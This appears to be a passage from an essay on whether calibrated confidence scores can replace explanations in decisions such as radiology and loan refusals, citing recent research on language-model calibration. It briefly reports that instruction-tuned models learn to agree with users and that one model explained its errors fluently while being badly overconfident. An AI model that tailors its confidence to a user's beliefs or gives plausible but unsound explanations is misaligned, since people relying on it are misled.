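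These results differ partly because Yoon and colleagues compared finished reasoning models with ordinary chat versions, while Ma and colleagues followed one model through its training. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found that calibration depends on the stage of training. Models trained to imitate written reasoning often became worse calibrated on factual questions, and reinforcement learning then partly corrected this.

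According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before developers turn them into assistants. Training them to follow instructions and earn good ratings then worsens calibration, even when it improves accuracy. One reason is that models learn to agree with the user, so their confidence depends on what the user believes as well as on the evidence. Raters may also prefer answers that sound sure, as Michael and colleagues suggest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the tests, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, making guessing the better strategy.

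Developers can train a model to state better confidence, but the repair may not carry over to new subjects. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, after calibration training on maths problems, was well calibrated on other maths problems but still poorly calibrated on factual questions. Stated confidence can also still discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after such training, models tend to state the same few numbers for both. Newer training methods reportedly make progress on this. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), for example, most of the model's remaining errors had low stated confidence after training.

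Customers who can't retrain a model can still change the instructions they give it. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) asked models to judge texts, warned them that they had been overconfident, and told them to argue for both answers before deciding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced a version of ECE from 8.9% to 3.8%. Older models lost some accuracy under these instructions, but newer ones did not.

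This needs no labelled cases, but it matters partly because other repairs are becoming harder for outsiders to make. The Claude models have never given customers the probabilities of the words they produce, and Google's Gemini models stopped providing them with version 3.1 Pro. A hospital using one of these models can recalibrate only the confidence numbers the model gives in its answers.

Progress on confidence estimates is less useful if it doesn't extend to the cases where people most need a warning. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which models made steadily more errors as topics became rarer, but their confidence did not fall in proportion. The evidence so far supports a narrower version of the second premise: developers can repair confidence on kinds of data they have prepared for, and the best recent models need less repair on those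 data.

### Four objections

Even a good repair to a model's confidence takes time. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner on Monday and confirms the first diagnoses from its scans three weeks later. Until then the hospital has no labels, and without them no method can guarantee a calibrated score unless it makes assumptions about the shift. But a heat map is available for the first patient, and a radiologist can apply knowledge that the model lacks, such as that a chest drain does not prove there is still air around the lung.

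A defender of the argument can reply that some repairs, such as ensembles, are also available on Monday. But these mostly lower the score without showing which kind of image is the problem. Once the labels arrive, a new score may make the heat map unnecessary until the next scanner is introduced. Explanations could therefore be useful for a limited time after each shift.

A calibrated average can also hide groups for which the score is wrong. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 1,000 images.

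| Patients | Images | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a chest drain | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| With a chest drain | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The ECE is zero, but a radiologist who trusts the 80% will be badly misled about patients with drains. The usual solution is to calibrate each group separately, a form of multicalibration. This works if somebody thinks to check drains and has enough labelled images of them. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 possible combinations, and many will have no labelled cases. Heat maps could help developers decide which characteristics to check. A separate score for each group would then give the warning, and the radiologist might no longer need the maps.

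The repaired score also leaves out what only the person knows, such as a patient's history, but the radiologist can combine that history with the score without seeing an explanation. An explanation helps if it shows which evidence the model has already used, so that she doesn't count it twice. Better calibration would not remove that benefit. The direct evidence for it is modest, mainly the gain of about one point in the house-price experiment.

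Finally, an explanation can show what the model is doing wrong, which even a well-calibrated confidence score cannot. A radiologist who sees a score of 60% knows to be careful. If the explanation highlights the drain, she also knows to ignore the drain and look along the edge of the lung.

But she has to recognise the fault, and that may be hardest when the data are most unusual. According to the survey of rare topics, people ask a model about them precisely because they know too little to check the answer. A radiologist who has never seen a rare disease cannot tell from a heat map whether the model is using the right shadow. An explanation is most useful when the case is unfamiliar to the model but familiar to the person. One example may be a portable X-ray machine that was missing from the training data but that the radiologist has used for years.

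Written explanations can also mislead, because a model may describe a mistake fluently and still judge poorly. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models tried to identify a teenager's writing, and most of them treated an informal style as a sign of youth. One model explained this error in detail, yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six when it judged the passages without being told anything about them. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. The study was small, and the finding about style depends largely on one passage that the researchers designed to mislead. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model's explanations will be sound when its confidence scores are not.

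### Uses that calibration was never meant to serve

All of this concerns one person deciding about one case. Developers also use explanations to find out what is wrong with a model, and calibration can't replace them for that purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that got every answer wrong would still have zero calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time.

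Developers have to know what causes a model's mistakes to reduce them. They may use low confidence scores to choose which images to examine, and heat maps of these images may show that the model relies on drains. They can then add training images of patients with drains and healed lungs, and check whether the mistakes become rarer. Zhao and colleagues went further, correcting an arithmetic error by switching off one component of a language model.

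Explanations suit this work better than they suit decisions at the bedside. Developers can compare hundreds of maps, spend days on them, and test their suspicions by changing the model. A misleading map wastes their time, but at the bedside it might lead to the wrong treatment. Developers would still need to do this work if confidence scores improved, because each new shift in the data can expose a new fault.

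Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know the reasons for it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that such refusals are right 90% of the time. Even if that figure is perfectly calibrated, it gives the applicant nothing to dispute. If the bank explains that the refusal depended on two missed payments, the applicant can show that another customer with the same name missed them.

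For this purpose, the explanation must describe what determined the decision. If it were plausible but inaccurate, the applicant would correct the wrong record, and the bank would refuse the loan again. A plain list of the records the bank used, with the changes that would have reversed the decision, may serve the applicant better than a heat map or chart of feature values.
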